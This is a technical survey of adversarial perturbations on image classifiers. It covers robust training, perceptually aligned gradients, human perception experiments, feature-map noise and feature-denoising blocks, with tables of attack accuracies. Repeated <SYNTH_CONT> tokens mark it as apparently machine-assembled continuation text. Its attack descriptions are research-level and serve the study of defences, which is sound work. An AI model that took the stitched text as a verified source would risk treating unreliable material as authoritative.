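Menn and colleagues trained 100 networks on digits and found that much of a perturbation can change when only the starting weights change. Leftover random weights could explain this, and so could features that happen to overlap differently in each network. Scaling down the starting weights without changing their pattern could help tell these explanations apart, because the leftover weights should shrink in proportion. Melamed and colleagues did this but measured only the length of the perturbations, not their appearance.

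## The same attack on robustly trained networks

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. If the same attack produces different-looking perturbations on a standard network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture, the difference must come from the weights.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three networks: a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for a nine-class version of ImageNet. They first plotted the input gradients, with values scaled and extremes clipped but no smoothing. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

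They then ran PGD with budgets large enough to change an image visibly. The attack produced noisy versions of the original image against standard networks, but against adversarially trained networks it often produced images that could pass for another class. The table gives the L2 budgets, with the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value in brackets, in levels out of 256.

| Images | Budget during training | Budget for the pictures |
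|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 (14 levels) | 4 (36 levels) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 (1.4 levels) | 4.7 (22 levels) |
| Nine-class ImageNet | 1 (0.7 levels) | 40 (26 levels) |

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, robustly trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3. They used PGD to find images that strongly activate a single unit in the layer just before the class scores. The search took 200 plain gradient steps in pixel values, without the rescaled frequencies that Olah and colleagues used to reduce noise. Its nominal L2 budget of 1,000 set no limit, because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. The resulting images showed recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs, whether the search started from a photograph or random noise, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starts.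 The same search on a standard ResNet-50 gave images that looked meaningless or much like the starting image.

### What the comparison rules out

Tsipras and colleagues used the same attack and budget on standard and robustly trained networks, and only the standard ones produced noisy-looking perturbations. So neither gradient search nor the layout of the layers, which is the same in both kinds of network, is enough to make a perturbation look noisy. Training can counteract grain from pooling and striding, for example through the first-layer filters, which are the last the gradient passes through before it reaches the pixels. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) found that an adversarially trained ResNet-20 had smoother first-layer filters and that its perturbations were mainly low-frequency.

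The search procedure still matters, since Fort and Whitaker obtained recognisable scenes from standardly trained networks by changing only the search.

A perturbation of length 40 has room for a visible object, but the standard networks' perturbations stayed noisy at that length, so the large budgets alone don't explain the difference between the two kinds of network. Their input gradients also differ, and so do small L2 steps, which are scaled copies of the gradients. However, these gradients mostly trace what is already in the photograph, so they don't show that a small perturbation would contain a recognisable object of another class.

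Engstrom and colleagues came closer to testing this. They altered one image until the robust network's activations for it approached those for a second image, while limiting how much the first image could change. Even under a tight limit, some visible features of the second image appeared in the first. Small perturbations also rarely fool a robust network. When PGD was limited to perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 3, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 81.91% accuracy on nine-class ImageNet, compared with 4.74% for the standard one.

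Both teams judged the pictures by eye. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* points out that claims about robust networks matching human vision are based mostly on visualisations.

A more serious difficulty is that adversarial training itself uses gradient attacks, so it may remove only the patterns those attacks find. One reason to suspect this is that textures Co and colleagues generated without gradients fooled an adversarially trained network almost as often as its standard version.

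Adversarial training might also leave noise-like weaknesses in place but make them hard to find by following the gradient, which is called gradient masking. Tsipras and colleagues think this is less likely because following a robust network's gradient leads to images of other classes. But the gradient could do that when large perturbations are allowed and still miss small ones that fool the network. Networks that became robust by other means provide better evidence.

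### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Standard training lowers the loss at the training images without directly controlling how the loss changes around them. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) notes, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. In robust training, the loss also depends on the gradients, so they can't change arbitrarily without affecting it.

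Tsipras and colleagues explain the effect through the features that robust training discards. In a linear classifier, write wᵢ for the weight of pixel i and cᵢ for the pixel's usefulness (the size of the average of y · xᵢ). Under an L-infinity attack with budget ε, a pixel whose weight has the correct sign adds to the average score for the correct label

|wᵢ| · (cᵢ − ε)

A pixel is worth using in standard training whenever cᵢ is above 0, but in adversarial training only if cᵢ is above ε.

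For example, suppose one feature is either +1 or −1 and gives the right label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the label. The average of these weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time, so a standard classifier will rely on it. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 away from the label reverses the sign of each weak feature's mean, and their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, and its gradient has one large entry instead of 10,000 small ones.

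The same thing happened when Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 41.08 to 13.69. They also trained a classifier in the standard way on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Choosing these pixels requires no attack, so in this simple case the weak patterns disappear even without training against a gradient search.

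Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more geometric explanation. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At any image, the gradient g splits into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. If someone adds a little random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, the network's output changes by g · u, where u is the noise, and the average squared change is

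σ²‖g‖² = σ²‖g_on‖² + σ²‖g_off‖²

Noise off the surface accounts for ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖² of this change, which is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. So if a network is insensitive to changes off the surface, its gradient must lie mostly along the surface, where changes look like differences between real images.

This equivalence does not explain why robust training would reduce g_off more than g_on. Srinivas and colleagues suggest a reason, using a training method that adds λ‖g‖² to the loss. The network needs g_on to tell the training images apart, so shrinking g_on raises the ordinary loss, while shrinking g_off does not. Suppose g_on has length 1 and g_off has length 3, so 90% of the squared length is off the surface. If training reduces g_off to 0.3 and leaves g_on alone, that share falls to 8%. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust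 training works this way.

The researchers tested the idea on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. Some were trained adversarially, some with the gradient penalty, and others with randomised smoothing, which trains a network on images with random noise and averages its predictions over many noisy copies of each image. The researchers compared the networks' gradients with those of an image-generating model, whose gradients point towards more typical images of the class. They scored the similarity with a measure that matches human judgements of images well.

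With all three methods, giving the robustness term more weight in training first made the networks less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. Their gradients also became more similar to the generating model's. With still more weight, sensitivity along the surface fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar again.

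Recognisable gradients therefore do not require training against PGD. However, neither alternative is fully independent of gradient attacks or averaging. The gradient penalty is close to training against one small L2 step, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖, and averaging over noisy copies can remove grain by itself.

The experiment also doesn't show that the lost directions were useless. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Compression tends to lose faint detail, so the estimate probably puts many weak but useful patterns off the surface. The results fit both explanations, and a standard network's gradient may contain both non-robust features and directions unrelated to the images.

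### Classifying several resolutions at once

Attacks on the networks in *Ensemble everything everywhere* produced recognisable perturbations, even though the networks were not adversarially trained. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan replaced the first layer of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet with one that takes in four copies of an image together, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. They then trained the network further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the ordinary labels.

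They also added a separate classifier to each of many layers and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and took 400 gradient steps towards a chosen label. On their own model, this produced recognisable pictures, such as an apple. The same procedure produced noise-like patterns on a standard ResNet-152, and suggestive patterns but not real images on a leading adversarially trained network. They proposed that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. Their best combinations of networks kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

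In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the published code and attacked them on 100 test images at the same budget. Each row after the third adds a change to the PGD attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
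| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss, among other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. (These are corrected figures, because a bug in the first version of the evaluation allowed perturbations ten times too large.) The robustness figures reported before this evaluation were too high because of gradient masking. The random noise and shifts made the loss jump between nearby images, and CrossMax made the gradient less useful to the attack.

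Some of the successful perturbations were recognisable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. So attacks on the network could produce clear pictures at large budgets, even though small perturbations with no visible meaning could still fool it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that also gave interpretable gradients but little robustness.

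The pictures may be clear partly because of how gradients pass back through the copies. Each value in the 4 by 4 copy covers a block of about 8 by 8 pixels, so the gradient through that copy varies smoothly whatever the network has learned. This favours broad shapes, much as Fort and Whitaker's search at several resolutions did. A recognisable gradient is therefore not proof that a network relies on the same features as people do.

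### Experiments with people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether people respond to the patterns. They computed perturbations from ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, showed people each altered image for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The largest L2 budget was 30, or about 20 brightness levels per pixel value.

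At this budget, perturbations from a network trained with an L2 budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category, while perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time with the robust network's perturbations; guessing would give 11%. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, did no better than leaving the image alone. The effect hardly changed for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

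This is the strongest evidence that robust networks' perturbations have visible content, because it comes from other people's answers rather than the researchers' impressions. However, the perturbation budget was ten times the one used in training, and perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong for people to make errors at the same rate as a second robust network.

Perturbations made using standard networks can also influence people, though much less. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks together, after adding a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They used an L-infinity budget of 32 on the 256-level scale and showed the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds to 38 people, who then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some images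 had the same perturbation flipped vertically, which preserves its size and texture but means it no longer lines up with the photograph.

People were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person's results on one pair of classes. In another test, the picture showed neither of the two classes people could choose, and they chose the attack's target significantly more often than chance.

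*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appear to be the same 38 people. The real perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the control, or 0.66 standard deviations. Some of this increase could come from perturbations hiding important parts of the animal. With unlimited viewing time, people still made more errors on cats and dogs with the real perturbations (13.5% compared with 8.9%).

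Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each with almost 400 people, no time limit and L-infinity budgets from 2 to 16 levels. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. One version had a perturbation that made networks more likely to answer "cat". The other had a perturbation that made networks less likely to answer "cat", a mirror image of the first perturbation, or a perturbation towards a third class. People agreed with the networks more often than chance in all three experiments, and the effect grew with the budget. The 95% confidence intervals were 3 to 5 points above 50% in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points above in the other two.

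These results are compatible with the near-zero effect that Gaziv and colleagues found for a standard network. People choosing between two versions of one photograph can show a slight preference that would rarely change which animal they name. Elsayed and colleagues also attacked many networks together. In one example they show, the altered cat looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks. This fits Menn and colleagues' finding that averaging over networks brings out shapes hidden in single perturbations.

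It is less clear whether people can read patterns that look like pure static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate the labels networks give to many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues) found only weak agreement between people and networks. This agreement varied greatly between people and images, and dropped to near chance in better controlled experiments. What remained seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Such guesses can't easily explain the result with mirrored perturbations, because mirroring doesn't change their colours.

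## Noise in the feature maps

A perturbation too faint to see in a photograph can visibly change a network's feature maps. Xie and colleagues passed clean photographs and their perturbed versions through the same standard ResNet-50 and plotted the feature maps from res3, a block of layers in the middle of the network. They made the perturbations using PGD with a budget of 16 on the 256-level scale. On clean photographs, the maps were active mainly where the object was. On perturbed ones, the same channels were also active across areas with no relevant content. In one example, the network labeled a perturbed photograph of a digital clock "space heater".

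Xie and colleagues think these stray activations overwhelm those from the object and lead the network to the wrong label. This assumes that the later layers use strong activations as evidence that something meaningful is present.

### What the pictures show

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, also showed noisy feature maps. Their res3 maps come from a ResNet-50 after a single FGSM step with a budget of 10, so the effect doesn't need PGD's many steps. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, found noisy maps in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and noted that the effect differs between channels. Their comparison, which they call quantitative, consists of randomly selected maps shown side by side.

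The speckle in these maps is much coarser than the grain of a typical perturbation. A res3 map has 28 by 28 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels in a 224-pixel photograph. The map can represent at most 14 cycles across the image, while the photograph can represent 112. Speckle in a map means that the channel's response changes from one block to the next. If a perturbation covered the whole image evenly with fine stripes, a channel that detects such stripes would have a smooth map, because it would respond equally everywhere.

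Xie and colleagues acknowledge that feature noise is easy to see but hard to measure. Comparing it between networks is even harder, because a new block or a different training method changes the size and distribution of all the activations. They still believe that the noisy appearance reflects something real about adversarial images.

### How a small change grows

The budget limits the change to the pixels but not the change to the activations. Each layer can stretch a change, and the stretching multiplies. *DeepDefense* (2025) gives the limit: if layer k can lengthen a change by a factor of at most gₖ, then after L layers

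‖change in the activations‖ ≤ g₁ · g₂ · … · g_L · ‖δ‖

Ten layers with a factor of 1.3 each could make a change almost 14 times as long.

The same limit applies to random noise, but an adversarial perturbation comes closer to it. Suppose each layer doubles any change along one of 100 directions and halves changes along the other 99. After three layers, a change of length 1 along the first direction grows to length 8. A random change of length 1 typically has only 1% of its squared length along that direction, so it ends up with a length of about 0.8.

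Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the growth in Inception v3. For a clean image x and an altered version x′, they computed at each layer l

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l is the list of activations and ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. They averaged the results over 30 images, which they had perturbed by taking four sign steps against three networks together, with a budget of 16. By the top layer, the adversarial change was much larger than the change from Gaussian noise. They do not say whether they matched the noise to the perturbation in size, however, so some of the gap could come from a difference at the start.

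They also tried to remove the perturbations by training a second network to restore the original pixels. The attacks did not take this network into account. The table shows the results for perturbations with a budget of 16.

| Images given to Inception v3 | Average pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Perturbed, then restored | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The restoring network removed more than 60% of the pixel error without improving accuracy. The remaining error grew from layer to layer until it was almost as large as the effect of the full perturbation. Liao and colleagues then trained another version to match Inception v3's label scores instead of the pixels. Its output had more pixel noise than the perturbed images, but the change at the top layer was close to that from Gaussian noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. The amount of noise in the pixels is therefore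 a poor predictor of the amount at the top layer.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) provides a better-matched comparison with random noise. It tested VGG-16 with adversarial perturbations and with Gaussian noise that had the same statistical properties, then compared heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. At every attack strength, the perturbations changed the heatmaps more than the noise did. Such heatmaps usually explain one particular label, so a change of label could account for part of the difference.

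*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) found that a standard network's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations rose layer by layer, while its sensitivity to Gaussian noise peaked early, at the third layer. The study attributed the rise to the rectifiers and found that convolutions counteracted it. A rectifier can't increase the difference between two inputs, but it can increase the difference relative to the activations. For example, if a perturbation changes (−10, 1) to (−10, 2), the change is 9% of the original total magnitude. After the rectifier, (0, 1) becomes (0, 2), and the change is 100%.

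The growth is often concentrated in one place. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the average squared change per activation at successive stages of a network and divided each value by the one before to get a growth factor. They used images that were cropped, flipped or altered with random noise to set an upper bound for normal growth at each step. Across 12 combinations of network and image collection, at least one step exceeded its bound for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. The largest of these growth factors made up 70% of their sum on average. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, it most often occurred between res3 and res4, just after the maps that Xie and colleagues drew. In VGG networks trained on ImageNet, it was usually the first step.

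Random noise is a fairer comparison here than cropping and flipping, which already change the pixels a great deal and so leave less room for the difference to grow later.

### Measuring the noise itself

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, tried to quantify feature noise with a signal-to-noise ratio based on the image's peak pixel value divided by the root-mean-square change in the activations. For a standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell from 160 at the input to 23 after the first residual block. When they gave the network a first layer with more and larger filters, followed by max pooling, it fell only from 152 to 90. Across eight versions of the network, those with higher ratios after the block generally had higher accuracy under PGD.

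This measure uses the image's peak value as the signal even when the noise is in the activations, which is the problem Xie and colleagues described. A block that multiplied every activation by five would cut the ratio to a fifth without making the noise any stronger relative to the features. The fall from 160 to 23 could therefore partly reflect a change of scale.

Suresh and colleagues also computed the spectrum of the change in 12 first-layer channels. In the standard network, PGD perturbations produced strong high frequencies in these channels, but so did Gaussian noise, whose spectrum at the input had no pattern. Some of the fine grain in early feature maps therefore comes from the first layer's filters and would appear with any noise.

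In the altered network, the change after the first layer was almost entirely low-frequency. But the attack had adapted to this network, and its perturbations were already low-frequency at the input. The smoother result therefore can't be attributed to filtering alone.

Suresh and colleagues also show feature maps from a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 to make the noise visible. They chose some of the maps to best illustrate the effect. They also show the maps from the first 16 filters, and the standard network's again look much noisier under attack.

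### Noise or false evidence

A large change in the activations isn't necessarily noise. Suppose the clean activations in a map add up to 100. Adding 0.1 at each of 500 positions gives E = 0.5, and so does adding 50 at a single position. The first change would look like static and the second like a compact object that isn't there. Neither Liao and colleagues' measure nor the signal-to-noise ratio is designed to detect this difference in arrangement.

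The last layer of a typical convolutional network can't detect it either. *CIFS* (2021) describes how the network averages each channel over all positions and computes the label scores as weighted sums of these averages. Scattered activations and a compact false object have the same effect on the scores if they raise a channel's average by the same amount. Stray activations don't cancel out in the average, because rectified values can't be negative.

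*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) examined these averages in a ResNet-18. In the standard network, perturbed images increased activation in channels that count against the correct label. Adversarial training reduced activation in these channels and increased it in those that support the correct label, which brought the activations closer to those for clean images. The direction of the attack's effect is partly guaranteed, since an attack can change the label only by shifting the weighted sums. The sums could shift through a few channels or many, but *CIFS* cites a finding by Bai and colleagues (2021) that perturbed images activate the channels more uniformly than clean ones. This suggests that many channels each contribute a little, as we would expect if attacks exploit interference between features.

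*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) measures false evidence before the last layer. It uses small additional classifiers that estimate the probability of each label from one layer's activations. For an attack aimed at label t, the "disruption" at layer l is

p(t | f_l(x + δ)) − p(t | f_l(x))

If the classifier at some layer gives the target label, "space heater", a probability of 2% for the clean photograph and 60% for the perturbed one, the disruption there is 0.58. Activation changes unrelated to the target would not be expected to raise its probability consistently. The study found that disruption introduced in early layers increased as it passed through the network. At least part of this growing disruption is therefore organised evidence for the wrong label, even if a single feature map looks like noise.

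Both descriptions can be true of the same activations. A person looking at one channel sees activity in the wrong places. The next layer combines hundreds of channels, and their errors may be correlated in ways that aren't visible in any single map.

### Whether the attack determines the pattern

A direct test would apply several attacks to the same network and images, with perturbations of equal size, and compare the feature maps. It would need at least ordinary PGD, PGD restricted to low frequencies, a search without gradients, and random noise. No one appears to have published this test. Sharma and colleagues produced smooth perturbations by restricting their frequencies, blurring them, or shrinking and enlarging them. They report similar trends in how well the three kinds fool networks, but we can't infer from this what the feature maps look like.

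The closest experiment is by Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*. They attacked a ResNet-50 in two ways, both meant to change the activations in its last block as much as possible. One attack added a faint perturbation to the whole image, and the other replaced a small patch in the corner with an unrestricted pattern. Each attack used the same perturbation on every image.

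| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked ResNet-50 | Accuracy of a separate ResNet-18 | Where the activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 70.1% | – |
| Faint perturbation | 16.1% | 33.2% | Across the whole map |
| Patch | 0.7% | 63.0% | Mainly near the patch |

The patch did more damage to the attacked network without spreading changes evenly across the map. It also changed fewer channels, but more strongly. *BlurNet* (2019) similarly reports that stickers on road signs caused a spike in the first layer's maps at the sticker's position. An attack can therefore succeed without adding noise across the whole map. But the patch attack also followed gradients, and a patch is neither smooth nor small in the usual sense, so these results can't separate the effect of the gradient search from that of the perturbation's shape.

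Yun and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the search method. With a budget of 8/255, growth exceeded its normal bound for 99.9% of PGD images and 93.9% of FGSM images, but only 76.4% of Carlini–Wagner images. A perturbation can therefore change the label without unusual growth at any step.

They also built a detector that estimates the middle layers' activations from those of a later layer and checks for large errors. Given one attacked and one clean CIFAR-10 image, it gave the attacked image the higher score at least 96.9% of the time for FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the figure was 85.4%, despite a larger budget than PGD's. Perturbations found without gradients thus seem to disturb the middle layers less distinctively, though the detector does not measure how noisy the maps look.

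A smooth perturbation could still produce a speckled res3 map. Guo and colleagues' perturbations from the lowest eighth of the frequencies can have up to about 14 cycles across the photograph in each direction, which is as fine as a res3 map can show. Their attack with the lowest 1/32 would be a better test. Its finest wave takes about eight cells of the map to complete one cycle, which is too slow to account for speckle from cell to cell, so that speckle would have to come from the network's response to the perturbed photograph.

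## Networks that denoise their features

If stray activations in the feature maps lead a network to predict the wrong label, filtering them out should help it predict the right one. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding filters to ImageNet networks, and the networks with filters withstood attacks better than those without. But all the networks had also gone through adversarial training, which makes it harder to tell how much the filters contributed.

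### The denoising block

Each filter sits inside a small unit called a denoising block, which takes in a layer's feature maps and returns maps of the same size. Write xᵢ for the list of activations at position i, with one entry per channel. The block works as follows:

1. A filter computes a new list yᵢ for each position by combining activations from several positions.
2. A 1 by 1 convolution multiplies each yᵢ by a matrix W of learned weights. This mixes the channels at a position but not the positions.
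3. The block adds the result to the original activations, so its output is zᵢ = xᵢ + W · yᵢ.

A filter that suppresses noise can suppress useful activations too, so the addition keeps the originals available. Because the network learns W, training determines how much the filtered version counts. Xie and colleagues tried five filters:

| Filter | Output yᵢ | Positions j |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means, Gaussian | Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ), with f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d) | Whole map |
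| Non-local means, dot product | (1/N) Σⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ) xⱼ | Whole map |
| Bilateral | Weighted mean, with Gaussian or dot-product weights | 3 by 3 neighbourhood |
| Mean | Plain average of the xⱼ | 3 by 3 neighbourhood |
| Median | Middle value of the xⱼ, channel by channel | 3 by 3 neighbourhood |

Here N is the number of positions, d is the number of channels, and θ and φ are learned 1 by 1 convolutions. The Gaussian version replaces each position's activations with a weighted average over the whole map, giving the most weight to positions with similar features. Transformers use the same calculation, called self-attention, to combine information from different patches.

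This example shows what the local filters do to a single row of one feature map. An object produces activations of 6 at three positions, and an attack adds a stray activation of 3 at the second position. The filters are three positions wide and treat everything beyond the row's edges as 0.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed map | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
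| Mean filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Median filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Block output, mean filter and W = 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The mean filter lowers the stray peak from half the height of the object's peak to a sixth, but it also blurs the object. The block then adds the unfiltered map back, so the stray peak in its output is a third as high as the object's. The median filter removes the stray activation completely, but it would leave most of a stray patch three positions wide, because such a patch has the same shape as the object.

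The mean filter spreads the stray activation out without reducing its total, which is 3 before and after. In the last layers, the network averages each channel over all positions, and smoothing doesn't change that average, apart from edge effects. A mean-filter block just before the averaging therefore does the same thing as a block with no filter. Smoothing can make a difference earlier in the network, because the layers that follow respond to the height of a peak as well as to the total.

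The dot-product version does not blur the map at all. Its formula can be rearranged as

yᵢ = M xᵢ, where M = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ

so it multiplies the activations at every position by the same matrix. This matrix strengthens combinations of channels that are strong across the image and weakens the others. Suppose a map has ten positions and two channels. The object gives (2, 0) at five positions, an attack gives (0, 1) at one, and the rest are zero. The filter turns (2, 0) into (4, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.1), so the object's activations go from twice as strong as the stray one to 40 times as strong. But if the attack adds 1 to the second channel at all ten positions, a background position with (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). The stray activation is as strong as before, and the object's channel is now active in the background too. This filter removes what is rare in the image, which need not be what the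 attacker added.

### Training and results on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues added a block at the end of each of ResNet-152's four main stages, res2 to res5. They trained the blocks and the rest of the network together, using only perturbed images. For each image, PGD took 30 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label, with an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 256-level scale. It started from a random perturbation in 80% of the batches and from the unaltered image in the rest. Training ResNet-152 without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

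The tests also used PGD with random target labels and a budget of 16. They were white-box, so the attack could use gradients computed through the filters. An image counted as correctly classified if the network gave it the true label, whatever the target was.

| Network | Unaltered images | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian non-local blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

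The best earlier accuracy under a 10-step attack was 27.9%, for an Inception v3 trained by a different method. Most of the improvement comes from the new adversarial training, which brought ResNet-152 to 52.5% without any denoising blocks. Adding the blocks raised accuracy by another 3.2 points.

To check whether the blocks helped only by making the network larger, Xie and colleagues trained a version with "null" blocks, which keep the 1 by 1 convolution and the addition but have no filter, so they compute xᵢ + W · xᵢ. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every kind of filter did better than the null blocks, including the versions with exactly as many weights as the null blocks. Every kind also did better than four ordinary residual blocks, which add more layers.

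The filter alone was not enough. Without the 1 by 1 convolution, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% against 10 attack steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% against 100. The network with no blocks reached 39.2% even against 2,000 steps, so adding the filter without the convolution made the network easier to fool. Without the addition, training failed.

The black-box tests used five strong attacks from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32. An image counted as correct only if the network labelled all five altered versions correctly.

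| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four local-filter blocks (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6–44.4% |
| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With a non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

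The 2017 winner was the image denoiser by Liao and colleagues. Two of the five attacks caused most of its failures, and it reached 13.4% accuracy against the other three.

The local filters did no better than the null blocks here. The non-local filters did about 2 points better, so comparing distant parts of the image seems to help more than smoothing. Adding a block after every residual block helped further, but there was no matching network with null blocks, so some of that gain could come from the extra weights.

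A network with non-local blocks also won the 2018 competition, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks. The runner-up reached 40.8%, and every other entry was below 10%. The competition compared complete systems, which differed in much more than their filters.

### Whether the gain comes from removing noise

Feature maps show much less speckle just after the filter than just before it. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary images to see whether the blocks help when there is no attack. On unaltered test images, ResNet-152 was 78.91% accurate without blocks, and every version with blocks was within 0.2 points of that. They took this as a sign that the blocks help specifically against feature noise, which appears only when someone attacks the network.

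The adversarially trained networks fit this explanation less well. The blocks raised their accuracy on unaltered images, which contain no perturbation to filter out, from 62.3% to 65.3%. This gain of 3.0 points is nearly as large as the gains under the two attacks, which were 3.2 and 3.4 points. Accuracy under the 10-step attack was 84% of the accuracy on unaltered images without the blocks and 85% with them. Under the 2,000-step attack, this ratio was 63% without the blocks and 65% with them.

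So the blocks may mainly help a network learn from perturbed images. Adversarial training greatly lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and a layer that compares distant parts of the image might recover some of it. The comparison with ordinary training does not rule this out, because a network that already classifies well has less to gain. Removing noise could still account for part of the effect, since the null blocks did worse with the same number of weights.

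### Attacks without a fixed target

An attack with a random target is easier to resist than one that may choose any wrong label, because with 1,000 labels the random target is rarely the easiest to reach. A targeted attack might have to make the network label a digital clock as a space heater, which is a distant and unrelated class, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the network labels it an analog clock.

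In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the first 1,000 ImageNet test images. Each attack was designed to raise the highest-scoring wrong label above the correct one, and which wrong label that was could change during the attack. At a budget of 16/255, they tested Xie and colleagues' published networks. At 4/255, they trained their own versions of these networks, along with a network that used a new training method and no filters.

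| Network | Unaltered, trained for 4/255 | Untargeted attack, 4/255 | Unaltered, trained for 16/255 | Untargeted attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial training with denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 66.8% | 7.5% |
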